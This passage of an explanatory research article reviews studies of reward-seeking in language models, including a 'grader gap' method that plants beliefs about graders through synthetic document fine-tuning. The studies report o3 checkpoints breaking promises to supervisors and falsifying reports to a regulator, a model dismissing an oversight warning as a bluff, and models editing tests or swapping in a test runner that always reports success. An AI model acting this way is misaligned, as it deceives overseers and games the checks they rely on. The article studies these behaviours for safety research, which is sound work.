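- Getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the policy does think about it. The post considers this unrealistic, and notes that reward-seeking would win more easily if it did help.
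- Effects from different environments simply add up.
- Training covers all environments in parallel and continues until the policy stops changing.

In the comments, one reader also pointed out that the model leaves out how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on local skill anyway, it might be easier to improve that skill, though one general strategy might also be easier to learn than hundreds of local ones. Another suggested that narrow motives could make good strategies easier to find than thinking about reward does.

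The most serious objection is probably that many skills, such as arithmetic, carry over well without involving reward. Varied training might then produce a better general problem-solver instead of a reward-seeker. The toy model predicts a reward-seeker mainly because reward-seeking is the only thing in it that carries over.

*Physics of RL* proposes testing the theory by first making reward-seeking more common through supervised training, then running reinforcement learning on single environments and on larger sets. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should need less of this initial boost when there are more environments.

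### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Training scores can't reveal reward-seeking, but changing the model's beliefs about its grader might. A model that follows its grader's preferences should behave differently when it believes those preferences are different. Researchers could state a new preference in the prompt, but models often distrust such statements. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

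They therefore used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, transcripts and manuals written as if some claim were true. A language model expanded each claim into about 4,600 documents. One claim was that OpenAI's automatic code graders prefer *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in Python, to ordinary loops. The documents described the graders' preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so a change in behaviour couldn't be simple imitation.

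Teaching a single preference didn't work when the researchers tried it with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required list comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must want them too and started using them. A model whose only preference is to help users could likewise infer what users want from the grader's preferences.

The solution was to teach two opposite preferences together. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure, called the *grader gap*, is

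share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when users want them

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points. If the documents merely made comprehensions more familiar, both shares would rise and the effect on the gap would mostly cancel out. Besides users, the researchers set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, which they expected to matter least. They also used two other coding-style choices, single or double quotes and two ways of handling errors.

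To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the check was still not a complete success.

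### Grader beliefs in o3 and in reward hackers

The main results come from saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints are from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

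| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents. But the rate fell to 9 percent after it read documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that preferred finishing the task. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. A second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

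Before testing honesty, the researchers measured the three coding styles at four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks, using 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. On average, the grader's advantage over each of the three alternatives grew during training. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and the promise task, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

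Gaps between users, leadership and European law stayed fairly flat. This suggests the change was specific to the grader, but doesn't prove it. If the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, any existing preference would become more visible, while a gap near zero would stay near zero. The researchers examined this and several other explanations separately, and none adequately explained the increase.

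They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack on programming tasks. Both had learned to edit the tests. The table shows the average grader gap for list comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than one trick. The difference between the two also fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward hacking more strongly. Results on most other tasks changed in the same direction, but Kimi K2.5's gaps on the promise task were smaller or negative, and very uncertain.

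### What the measurement can miss

The grader gap compares the grader only with the alternatives the researchers chose. A model might follow something else more strongly, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. The tasks were mostly short, and the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed the model in other ways, and the researchers didn't broadly compare the model before and after.

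With an unfamiliar model, a gap near zero is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model doesn't follow its grader or that the documents didn't work. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and models sometimes failed to use the new information in a task even though they could repeat it when asked. More capable models may also notice that the beliefs were planted.

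The method also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The gap would be the same whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect another goal.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, separates reward-seeking from *metagaming*, which is reasoning about oversight that isn't part of the scenario. A model can reason about its grader and then ignore it, or follow the grader without mentioning it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent.

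Evidence from inside other models suggests that some of this reasoning never appears in words. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's activations in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, it found separate internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to hack. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was using that representation to earn reward.

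### A hint about reward in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a much simpler test of o3 checkpoints. The prompt asks for one kind of number, even or odd, while a separate reward field indicates that the other kind will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the reward field more often than either the early checkpoint or the released version of o3.

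The model increasingly pursued the number when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when the name had a negative meaning, such as "cost" or "loss". It also decoded and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. Both results suggest that it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint.

The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after being told that doing so would be misaligned, or after being warned that a person would read its reasoning whenever it disobeyed the user. In some transcripts, the model's reasoning dismissed the warning as a bluff. These results make simple confusion about the instructions a less likely explanation, but a model that suspects a puzzle may still conclude that the developers really want it to follow the hint.

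In the comments, one researcher argued that the behaviour suggests the model cares about reward in the current episode, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would be unwise to reveal itself over a toy problem. The reply was that the model often convinced itself that it wouldn't get caught or that developers wanted it to be cunning. It also hadn't yet gone through safety training, so it had little reason to expect a penalty if caught. On this view, we can't tell from the test whether reward was the model's final goal.

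The released o3's lower rate is encouraging because that model had received safety training. But according to the same reply, o3 had partly learned to recognise safety tests and still hacked rewards in ordinary use.

### A general drive or a set of tricks

Training on flawed rewards doesn't always produce a strong general drive for reward. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a variety of hackable programming environments. Unlike some earlier researchers, they gave the models no documents about the hacks, and both models discovered hacks through reinforcement learning alone. Gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before starting, and sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

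Both models also hacked more often in new environments, mostly when the task resembled their training or when it was obvious how the score worked. In a maze task, a model could have found the reward function by searching the files. It exploited the function the few times it found it, but it usually didn't look very hard. In other tasks, the models often tried one exploit and gave up if it failed.

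Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had probably learned a collection of tricks, with a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. They found almost no wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage or helping malicious users. Even when they told gpt-oss-120b during training that reward hacking was unsafe and unacceptable, its hacking dropped briefly and then returned, and it showed no wider misbehaviour.

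This seems to conflict with the large grader gap in the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, but the two tests required different things of a model. Højmark and colleagues taught models what the grader preferred, and the models only had to change their coding style to satisfy it. In the maze, the model had to discover how the grader worked. A model could readily follow a preference it already knows but make little effort to discover one it doesn't.

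The result also fits poorly with the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied hacks may instead have encouraged separate tricks, because no single strategy worked everywhere. But nearly all their environments involved software, so the variety may have been too narrow to test the prediction. They add that training may have been too short, and that a small penalty on long answers may have discouraged the models from exploring.
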